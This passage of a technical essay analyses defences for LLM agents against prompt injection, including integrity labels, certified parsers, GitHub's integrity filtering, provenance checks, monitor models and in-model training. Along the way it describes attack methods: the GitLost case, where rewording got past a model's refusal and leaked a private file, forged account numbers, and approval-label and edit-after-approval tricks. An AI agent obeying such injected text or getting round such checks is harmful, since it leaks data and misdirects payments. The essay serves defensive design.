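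Better summaries would not fully solve this. The strongest models usually flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged a false account number, which looks like any other. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text and has no record of who wrote it. If *p*_L is the probability that it accepts a legitimate record and *p*_A the probability that it accepts a forged one, then

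*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 90% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 80% of forgeries. An attacker who copies the format exactly can bring TV down to zero.

Their solution preserves the record of who wrote what. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message unchanged through compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but Progent reads only the tagged messages. The software first checks that none of these messages is missing, altered or out of order, and it blocks all actions if the check fails. The researchers reran 40 attacked AgentDojo conversations with this protection, and none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

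An agent with integrity labels could use the same method, keeping the user's messages as trusted text and storing the summary as untrusted. By contrast, one possible change Microsoft lists for its release would let labels weaken as the software compacts a conversation. That would reduce refusals, but a summary of a stranger's email is no more trustworthy than the email.

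## Letting untrusted content lead to an action safely

Labels can stop a stranger's email from affecting what an agent does, but sometimes the user wants it to. Suppose a user says, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." Strict integrity, the low-water mark and CaMeL's fixed plans all rule this out, because a stranger's email would determine whether the calendar changes.

Someone or something therefore has to endorse at least part of the email. FIDES does this when its policy accepts a typed answer from the quarantined model. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 is stricter. It requires a valid change or no change for every possible input, so a developer needs a component that somebody could certify to do that.

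### Certifying a parser

Nobody can certify what a language model will do with every possible email, but a certifier can examine a short program that checks the model's output. Let *m* be the quarantined model, which reads the email *e*, and let *p* be a parser that accepts calendar entries in one fixed format. The certifier has to show that

for every string *x*, *p*(*x*) is either a valid calendar entry or a refusal.

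Because this holds for every string, it holds for *x* = *m*(*e*), whatever the email contains and whatever the model does with it. The model may have a backdoor or fall for an injected instruction, and the calendar still gets a valid entry or nothing. (Many meeting requests also carry an attachment in the iCalendar format, which has fixed fields for things like the start time. A program can read those without any model.)

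How much this protects the user depends on the format. A company might choose this one:

| Field | What the parser accepts | What the sender can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The address the mail server verified, if it is in the user's contacts | Nothing, unless an attacker has taken over a contact's account |
| Start | Any quarter-hour in an eight-hour day, over the next 60 working days | One of 1,920 times |
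| Length | 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes | One of four lengths |
| Place | A room on the company's list of ten | One of ten rooms |
| Title | "Meeting with" and the organiser's name, which the software fills in from the contacts | Nothing |

An attacker who has taken over a contact's account can choose among 1,920 × 4 × 10 = 76,800 entries, all of which look like ordinary meetings. If the format also let the sender write an 80-character title using the 95 printable ASCII characters, there would be 95⁸⁰ possible titles, more than 10¹⁵⁸, and some of them would be instructions. The calendar would display such a title harmlessly, but if the user later asked an agent to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, the agent would read it. A developer who wants to keep the sender's title has to store it with an untrusted label.

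The number of options is a poor measure of danger, though. A yes-or-no field has only two values, which is fine if "yes" adds a meeting and terrible if "yes" empties the mailbox. If *V* is the set of values the parser accepts and *L*(*v*) is the harm from acting on *v*, an attacker can cause harm up to

max *L*(*v*), taken over all *v* in *V*.

The user should therefore be able to tolerate every value the parser accepts, including values no honest sender would choose. In the calendar example, the worst a single entry can do is add a meeting that doesn't exist, which the user can delete. A hundred such entries could fill the calendar and cause another program to turn away real clients, so the software should also limit how many entries each sender can add.

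By saying "this email", the user picked the message, so the sender controlled only its content. Under a standing instruction to add every meeting request that arrives, the sender also decides when the endorsement happens. Myers and colleagues' robust endorsement rules out this influence. A standing instruction therefore needs a narrower format than a request about one email.

### How GitHub ranks what its agents read

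GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, uses integrity levels in its Agentic Workflows product. A developer describes a task in plain English, and GitHub runs an AI agent on it when something happens in the project's repository of files, such as someone posting an issue to report a bug or request a change. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub released the product to all its plans on 28 October 2026.

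Anyone with an account can usually post an issue on a public repository, so these agents work among strangers' text. A gateway program sits between the agent and GitHub. It gives every issue, comment and proposed change an integrity level and removes whatever falls below the workflow's minimum before the agent reads it. GitHub documents five levels:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
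| Approved | Posts by the project's owners, members and collaborators; proposed changes from inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; posts by trusted bots and listed users |
| Unapproved | Posts by other people who have contributed, or are contributing for the first time |
| None | Everything else, including posts by people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Posts by accounts on the project's block list |

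By default, the minimum is "approved" for public repositories, and there is no minimum for private ones. A developer can set the minimum to any level except "blocked", and the agent never gets posts from blocked accounts.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes Biba's strict integrity rules for reading and writing under another name. A component called a guard contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the labels. A small reference monitor then compares the labels without interpreting them. A developer can add another data source, such as a company's bug tracker, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. This keeps the monitor small enough to examine, as Anderson required, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the guard.

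GitHub softens strict integrity by letting a call succeed even when some of the requested items are too low in integrity. If an agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway leaves those items out and returns the rest. The agent may have no sign that anything is missing, so it could report that a project has no open bugs when strangers have reported twenty.

### Who can raise an integrity level

Trust in this system starts with the maintainers, who run the project. They endorse a proposed change by merging it. They can also list users as trusted, such as contractors, or put an approval label on a single issue. An optional feature lets them endorse a post with a thumbs-up or heart. The gateway counts that reaction only if it comes from someone at the "approved" level or higher, unless the developer changes the setting. A refusal label or a thumbs-down lowers a post to "none" by default, and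 the block list overrides everything.

Approval labels have a weakness that reactions avoid. According to GitHub's documentation, the gateway checks whether an issue has the label but not who added it. One of GitHub Next's examples uses `triaged` as an approval label, and many projects have an agent that reads new issues and sorts them by adding labels. If that agent can add `triaged`, a stranger may be able to write an issue that gets the agent to add the label, and a more powerful agent that accepts only approved content will then read the issue. Clark and Wilson's rule E4 would forbid this combination, because the agent that grants the approval has read the text it approves. A developer can prevent it by keeping approval labels off the list of labels any agent may add.

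The levels also depend mostly on who posted something, who may not be the person who wrote it. Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses, is on the trusted list, but its proposals often quote release notes by that software's developers. A maintainer who pastes a customer's email into an issue unintentionally raises the email to "approved", and in a private repository everything starts at "approved". Merging is a strong endorsement of code that reviewers have read, but they were probably checking whether the code works and may have paid little attention to a comment aimed at an agent.

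GitHub users can edit their own issues, and no documented GitHub rule removes an approval label after an edit. A stranger could therefore get a harmless issue approved and then change the text. Saving a hash of the approved text and checking it before the agent acts would catch the change, as it does for training data.

GitHub Next concedes that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's level. The project can put the account on the block list, but the list doesn't apply to preparatory steps that workflows can run before the agent starts. The filter on those steps applies only the minimum level and the list of allowed repositories. A blocked collaborator's posts still count as approved there, so a step that copies them into a file for the agent would bypass the block.

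### A separate job does the writing

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the agent to run with read-only permissions, so it cannot change anything on GitHub itself. To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that writes the proposed comment to a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job, which alone has write permissions, downloads the file. This job checks that each proposal has the right structure, limits the number of each kind, removes suspicious links and other dangerous patterns, and then makes the change.

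In Clark and Wilson's terms, the second job is a transformation procedure and the agent's file is unconstrained data. The developer lists which operations a workflow may use, much as an access triple lists which procedures a clerk may run. Rule E1 also requires that there be no other route to the data, and here the developer has to ensure that. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a developer grants directly.

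The job can satisfy C5 for the form of a comment but not for its meaning. It can make sure that the agent posts only one comment, but the comment is free text, so the agent could still write something plausible but inappropriate within its limits. The specification accepts this remaining risk. The calendar's title field has the same problem, but the public can read a comment immediately.

GitHub also applies integrity levels to what agents remember between runs. Each level has its own branch of the memory store, and only runs at that level may write to that branch. So an agent that reads strangers' issues cannot leave notes in the memory of an agent that accepts only merged code. The specification describes this attack as a violation of Bell-LaPadula's rule on writing up, but Bell-LaPadula allows writing up, and the rule that forbids it is Biba's.

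### What the filter costs a triage agent

GitHub's team uses Agentic Workflows to develop Agentic Workflows, and an automated report counts what the filter removes. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) recorded 439 removals over two days, 174 on 31 March and 265 on 1 April. A workflow called Auto-Triage Issues accounted for 235 of them (54%), and another triage agent for 80. Triage agents sort incoming reports, so their job was to read what the filter was removing.

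The removed posts were written by ordinary people reporting problems. The 439 removals include repeats of the same posts, because the agents ran on a schedule and encountered the same issues every time. Two issues turned up in nearly every run of some workflows. The count therefore overstates how much text the agents lost, but it still shows that the default minimum is incompatible with this kind of work.

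Lowering the minimum by one level would not have solved the problem. Every removed item had the tag for "none", but only 97 also had the tag for "unapproved". Since the levels are cumulative, a minimum of "unapproved" would have let those 97 through and still blocked the other 342.

The report sensibly suggests asking a maintainer to approve or close the two recurring issues. It also suggests a lower threshold for well-formed issues and automatic approval for issues that meet quality criteria. Both have the same flaw as using quality scores to label training data, because an attacker can write a well-formed issue as easily as a well-written web page. Automatic approval for people who have contributed before would be safer, because it relies on the project's history with the author.

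A better arrangement is to split the work between two agents. The first reads every issue, with the minimum set to "none", and may only choose from a fixed list of labels such as `bug`, `question` and `documentation`. None of these is an approval label, so the worst a stranger can do is get an issue sorted wrongly. A maintainer then reviews the sorted issues and approves the ones worth acting on. The second agent reads only approved content and proposes the code. For workflows that read everything, GitHub's documentation similarly advises reviewing outputs before applying them.

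### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows that leaked a private file. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a colleague's routine request and included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent read the file and put its contents in the public comment.

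The model refused some versions of the request, so the researchers kept varying the wording, as a real attacker would, until a slightly different version got through. Accounts differ on which check failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the refusals to guardrails built into GitHub's Copilot, while MCP Directory's *GitLost* identifies the check as a separate job that scans proposed outputs, and quotes a configuration file that names Claude as the model. In both accounts, the check that failed depended on recognising a bad request.

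Headlines overstated the attack, which Noma ran on its own repositories, with a couple of lines of placeholder text in the private file. According to MCP Directory, the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The agent reached the private one through a separate access token that the researchers had created with a broader scope. Several developers replied that anyone who gives an agent such a token is at fault. MCP Directory answers that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and guesses that some real organisations have made the same choice for convenience. That seems likely, since one token for everything is less trouble than one for each repository, but nobody has published a count.

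A secrecy rule like the one in FIDES would have blocked a public comment, because the agent's context became private once it read a private file. GitHub Next states that Agentic Workflows label and track private data but do not yet stop it from reaching the wrong place. The job that posts comments did not enforce such a rule either. It checked which action the agent proposed but accepted any text.

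The integrity filter's part in this is harder to judge. The quoted configuration takes the minimum level from a variable, so it doesn't show what level the run enforced or what level the planted issue had. If the researchers posted the issue from an account that owned the repository, the filter would have treated it as approved. The filter also works on what GitHub's tools return, so if a workflow copies the text of the triggering issue straight into the prompt, that text needs a separate check. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, includes a setting that skips a run before the agent starts, depending on the author's relationship to the project.

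Two settings were also too permissive. The token covered repositories the task didn't need, and GitHub's list of allowed repositories defaults to every repository the token can access. Restricting either one to the public repository would have prevented this leak, even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue.

Noma proposed that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. However, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that Noma published with GitHub's knowledge. The October release added isolated environments. Rojas reports that GitHub designed them to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

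### Checking where each argument came from

A parser checks a value's format, while a provenance check, like those in CaMeL, verifies who supplied it. For example, a payment tool might take the amount from an invoice but accept an account number only from the company's register of suppliers. A stranger could then send an invoice for too much money, but the tool could not pay it into the stranger's account.

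GitHub limits where an agent can act. By default, the job that posts a comment puts it on the issue that started the run, and gets that issue's number from GitHub's own record of the event. The agent can choose a different issue only if the developer has set the target to a wildcard, so an injected instruction to post on another issue has no effect under the default.

Provenance checks have a gap when untrusted text selects among trusted values. Suppose an agent may send a file to anyone in the user's contacts, and a stranger's email leads it to choose a former colleague who now works for a competitor. The check passes because the address came from a trusted list, even though the stranger influenced the choice. To catch this, the software has to label the choice as well as the value, which makes the call untrusted again. The designer then has to apply the parser's test and ask whether the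 user could accept every recipient on the list.

### Asking a person

A person can endorse content that no parser could handle. GitHub, for example, lets developers require a reviewer to approve any job that writes before it runs. The difficulty is approval fatigue, which Zhong and colleagues warned about.

GitHub's log shows 265 removals on 1 April. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would have taken a maintainer almost an hour and a half, mostly spent on issues the maintainer had already considered that day. GitHub's approval labels avoid this repetition because the maintainer approves an issue once and every later run can read it. Approving each item is much less work than approving each access, but an approval needs to lapse when the item changes.

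A maintainer who approves an issue by labeling it safe has to predict what an agent might do after reading it. A reviewer who approves the agent's finished comment can judge the actual result, but has to do so every time. Reviewing each action is worth the interruption when the action is rare and hard to undo, such as a large payment or a change to a list of trusted users, but not when the agent is sorting bug reports.

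The reviewer also needs to see where the content came from. In the GitLost test, a reviewer would have seen a reply containing placeholder text that didn't look private. Approval would have worked only if the screen also showed that the agent had taken the text from a private repository. Ordinary software should generate that screen from the recorded labels and the exact arguments of the call, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls any explanation it writes.

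### Asking another agent

Human review is slow, so developers often have a second model check the first. GitHub, for example, runs a threat-detection job over the agent's proposals before the job with write access applies them. This resembles separation of duty, which assumes that the parties do not collude. Collusion is hard for two employees because they have to find each other, agree on a fraud and trust each other to stay quiet. But the same text can fool two copies of one model in the same way, so the check can fail without any collusion.

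A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each copy misses 10% of attacks. If the copies' mistakes were independent, two would both miss 1% and three would all miss 0.1%. Now suppose that a share *c* of attacks exploits a weakness that every copy has, and that each copy misses any other attack independently with probability *q*. The share that gets past *k* copies is

*c* + (1 − *c*) *q*ᵏ.

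With *c* = 5% and *q* = 5.3%, each copy still misses about 10% of attacks. Two copies together miss about 5.3%, and adding more copies can't bring the miss rate below 5%. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats attacks as random. An attacker who can try many wordings, as Noma did, will keep trying until one hits the shared weakness, then use that wording every time.

Giving the second copy a different instruction, such as "look for attacks", may reduce the weaknesses it shares with the first but can't establish independence. Clark and Wilson preferred people with different motives, but a prompt only gives a model a different task, and the model faces no consequences if it gets the task wrong. Models from different developers probably share fewer weaknesses, though most were trained on much of the same web text, and a backdoor planted in that text could affect several of them.

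A more reliable way to separate agents is to control what each one reads. The checking agent can receive the user's request and the proposed call, restricted to typed arguments, but not the email that prompted the call. An instruction in the email then cannot reach the checker directly, even if both agents run on the same weights. The checker can still notice that a user who asked about a meeting did not ask for a payment. But it cannot judge whether the email supports the payment, because it hasn't read the email.

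Clark and Wilson's purchasing example shows how to extend this to a whole process. One agent writes the order from the buyer's request and reads nothing else. Another reads the warehouse's delivery records, and a third reads the supplier's invoice. Each fills in a fixed form with the supplier, the goods and the quantity, and an ordinary program pays only if the three forms match. The program takes the price from the order and the account number from the supplier register. Someone who emails a false invoice can influence only the agent that reads invoices, so the forms will not match and the program will not pay.

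The three agents can be copies of one model, because the protection comes from their separate sources. Clark and Wilson assume that employees do not collude. The company instead assumes that no attacker can write to all three sources and that the agents cannot send each other free text. It must also assume that the shared weights have no backdoor with a trigger that could appear in all three sources, such as a product name. Adding a new supplier to the register would bypass these protections, so the company should leave that step to a person who checks the account number by telephone.

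## How these controls compare with defences inside the model

Labels, parsers and monitors limit what the model can do if an attacker's text fools it. Many developers instead try to make the model harder to fool. This takes less work because nobody has to label data or write policies, and it leaves the agent free to act on whatever it reads. But the agent's safety then depends on the model's judgement.

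### Four ways to make a model resist injected text

Take the email that tells an agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Developers have four main ways to get the model to ignore it:

- They can train the model to rank instructions by source. In the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer's system message outranks the user, and both outrank text that a tool returns.
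- They can mark the untrusted text. Spotlighting puts delimiters around each tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result.
- They can fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to respond only to the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow instructions in the data.
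- They can add a detector, a separate model that looks for injections before the main model reads the text. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Software then removes the suspicious sentences or the whole tool result.

### The resemblance to Biba's ring policy

All four methods can be seen as versions of Biba's ring policy, which lets a program read anything without losing its integrity level. After reading the stranger's email, the agent can call the same tools as before. The only limit on the email's influence is the model's ability to recognise instructions it should not obey.

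This is an interpretation, and it fits detectors less well than the other methods. A detector is closer to the input filter that Clark and Wilson's rule C5 requires, except that nobody can certify a detector for every input. Once a text passes the detector, the agent reads it and keeps its full authority, as under the ring policy.

Defences inside the model also share the ring policy's strengths and weaknesses. An agent with these defences can still finish its work, such as paying an invoice or following a to-do list, just as the convoy planner can under the ring policy. But Biba's theorem does not cover the ring policy, and only experiments can measure how well a language model judges what it reads.

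### Results when attackers adapt

Those experiments are informative only if the attacks are strong. Researchers often test defences on a fixed set of injected texts, such as the one in AgentDojo, and a defence can pass by recognising those texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

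| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking text or repeating the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Running the agent again with a different request and looking for the same tool calls | 95% |

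The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences, but they show how much the fixed tests missed. Meta SecAlign, for example, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's own attacks. Automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of the scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

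Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence scores. Two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful answers rather than to stop injection. The instruction hierarchy was not among the 12, but Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of it on GPT-4o-mini. In those tests, existing, unadapted attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

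Weaker attackers also get through these defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version worked. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% when the defence was PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% when it was DataFilter, a model that strips injected instructions out of tool results.

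In one of these attacks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker added what looked like an ordinary billing notice with a new account number. PIGuard let it through because no sentence in it read as an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker. A better instruction detector would not have helped, because the attack consisted of false data. Fei and colleagues found the same weakness in models' summaries of long conversations.

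### How resistant current models are

Newer models are much harder to fool. Without any added defence, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching to a newer model reduced successful attacks more than adding most of the defences to GPT-4o-mini did.

AI companies now publish such figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

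The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing the June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

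A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, where attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Someone who sent one message to each of 10,000 agents, with a 0.41% chance of success each time, would take over about 41 of them.

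### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent, the defence that Fei and colleagues tested on summarised conversations, leaves the model unchanged and restricts its tool calls. Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced it in 2025. A language model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to write a list of permitted tools, with limits on their arguments. If the user asks to pay the rent into a particular account, the list might allow the payment tool only with that account number. An ordinary program checks every call against the list and blocks any that does not match. Developers can place this program between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent.

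Progent attaches no integrity labels, but its first list depends only on trusted text. Some tasks need tools that the request did not suggest, so by default a language model may update the list after reading tool results. The model can still grant permissions after reading this untrusted text, so the update step follows Biba's ring policy, although the rest of the design is stricter.

Progent also checks an argument's value without checking where the value came from. ELBA, the system in which agents write Haskell programs, can check both. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an agent compiling a bibliography may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce data of the type "trusted", so the type checker rejects any program that would write an entry from elsewhere.

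In tests by its designers, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and attacks aimed at the updating step succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the lists. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, approved step so that the updating model would permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

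| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most attacks, and the adaptive attack did not do better overall. But the agent completed far fewer tasks, and the defended runs made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

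The replication is small, covering one model with 7 billion parameters, eight user tasks in each setting and one template for the adaptive attack. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored the injections even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the updating model also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent-security tools built on this kind of control.

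Ma and colleagues tested a better attacker, and their results support the same conclusion. Across five models, their rewritten attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent and 1.8% against CaMeL. The Progent figures are a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, because to save money the researchers optimised the attacks against a different list-writing model from the one in the final test. Without attacks, Progent reduced task completion by only 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. GPT-4o wrote the lists in that test, which may explain why the reduction was smaller than in the replication.

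No published test has tried action-level controls against all the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used on other defences, which included attacks by hundreds of people. A fixed check on tool calls should be harder to beat, because persuasive text does not change it. The parts of these systems that still rely on a model's judgement, such as Progent's updating step, are the most likely to fail.

### When an agent cannot plan ahead

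AgentDojo suits defences that decide at the start what an agent will need, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 harder tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

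| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it writes its whole program before reading anything. Progent struggled to choose permissions when there were more tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT, which some of the AgentDyn researchers designed, also starts from a plan but can revise it. PIGuard removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. An agent that does almost nothing is hard to exploit, so these low attack rates are weak evidence of protection.

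Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, and Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may be the more practical defence. But their tests used one fixed attack template, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model 96% of the time.

AgentDyn also puts action-level controls at a disadvantage that they need not face in real use. Many integrity controls depend on a person approving the rare action that the rules cannot settle, but the researchers told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. CaMeL also needs security policies written for each setting, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests.

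ROPE, an action-level control, kept most of the agent's usefulness without fixing its plan in advance. It traces where sensitive arguments, such as account numbers, came from and blocks a call if the value came from untrusted content. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, agents completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without any defence, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded against ROPE. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma and several other AutoDojo researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result suggests that planning everything in advance causes much of the drop in task completion on AgentDyn, as ELBA's results suggested for AgentDojo.

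How much the user's request leaves open also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the request gives every detail, leaves details such as an account number to a document, or leaves the choice of action to the document. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, attacks succeeded on 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of these tasks. With Progent, the rates were 3.1%, 10.1% and 8.3%. When the action depends on a document, Progent's list often permits only tools that read, which stops the attack but also stops any legitimate task that needs to change something. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent's rate for these tasks was higher, at 20.8% (5 of 24 cases).

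### What integrity controls leave open

Even a perfect check on tool calls does not stop an agent from misleading its user. A poisoned document can make the agent give a false summary of a contract that the user then signs. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left such harms out of scope. Labels can help a little if the software shows the user that a summary draws on untrusted sources.

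An attacker can also do harm through actions that the rules permit. Fei and colleagues point out that a Progent list that allows payments without naming a recipient allows payments to anyone. Tighter rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. For example, GitHub's agents may post free-text comments, which an attacker could still misuse. Narisetty and colleagues want to test next whether an attacker can succeed using only permitted actions.

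Labels can be wrong from the start. Simon Willison has warned that an attacker may trick a user into pasting untrusted text into a request. The software then labels the text as the user's own. Fei and colleagues' protection for long conversations has the same limit, since it preserves whatever the user typed or pasted.

The controls also assume that nobody has tampered with the monitor. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, whose agents run continuously on a user's computer. Plugins for these agents run in the same process as the software that manages their tool calls. Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on the platforms that had not closed this route, whichever model the agent used. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof rules out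 sharing a process in this way.

### Whether to use both

The best reason to combine the two kinds of defence is that each covers harms the other misses. A monitor cannot check whether a summary is honest, but a well-trained model may ignore the injection that would have corrupted the summary. A model that follows fewer injected instructions also proposes fewer forbidden calls, so people get fewer approval requests. A monitor still limits the damage when an attacker finds wording that gets the model to comply.

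A second layer of defence adds less when the first already stops most attacks. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, Progent cut the number of successful attacks from 204 to 30 out of 389, and the agent completed 36 of 57 tasks instead of 38. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most attacks by itself, Progent cut successful attacks from 7 to 2, and the agent completed 36 tasks instead of 40. The smaller security gain may still justify the lost tasks for an agent that handles payments, but is unlikely to for one that sorts bug reports.

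Niu and colleagues found an even smaller benefit for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in 406 tests that include attacks through plugins, stored memory and injected text. Its attack success rate was already near 22% on every platform, and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra security, barely lowered it. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 70% to 22% on SeClaw, partly because SeClaw leaves out some of the features that attackers use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw against injections and attacks on stored data. A developer therefore has to test the model and its controls together.

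The case against adding layers is strongest for detectors. In Ma and colleagues' tests without attacks, the detector PIGuard reduced task completion by 23 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But no number of detectors guarantees a limit on what a determined attacker can do, and a developer who relies on the number of layers may give the agent more authority than it should have.

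To choose between defences, a developer can assume that the model follows every injected instruction and check what the monitor would still allow. If the possible damage is tolerable, better training and perhaps a detector can make it less frequent, and the developer can drop any layer that makes the agent fail too many tasks. If the agent could still empty a bank account, another detector does not solve the problem, and the developer should remove the permission or require a person's approval.
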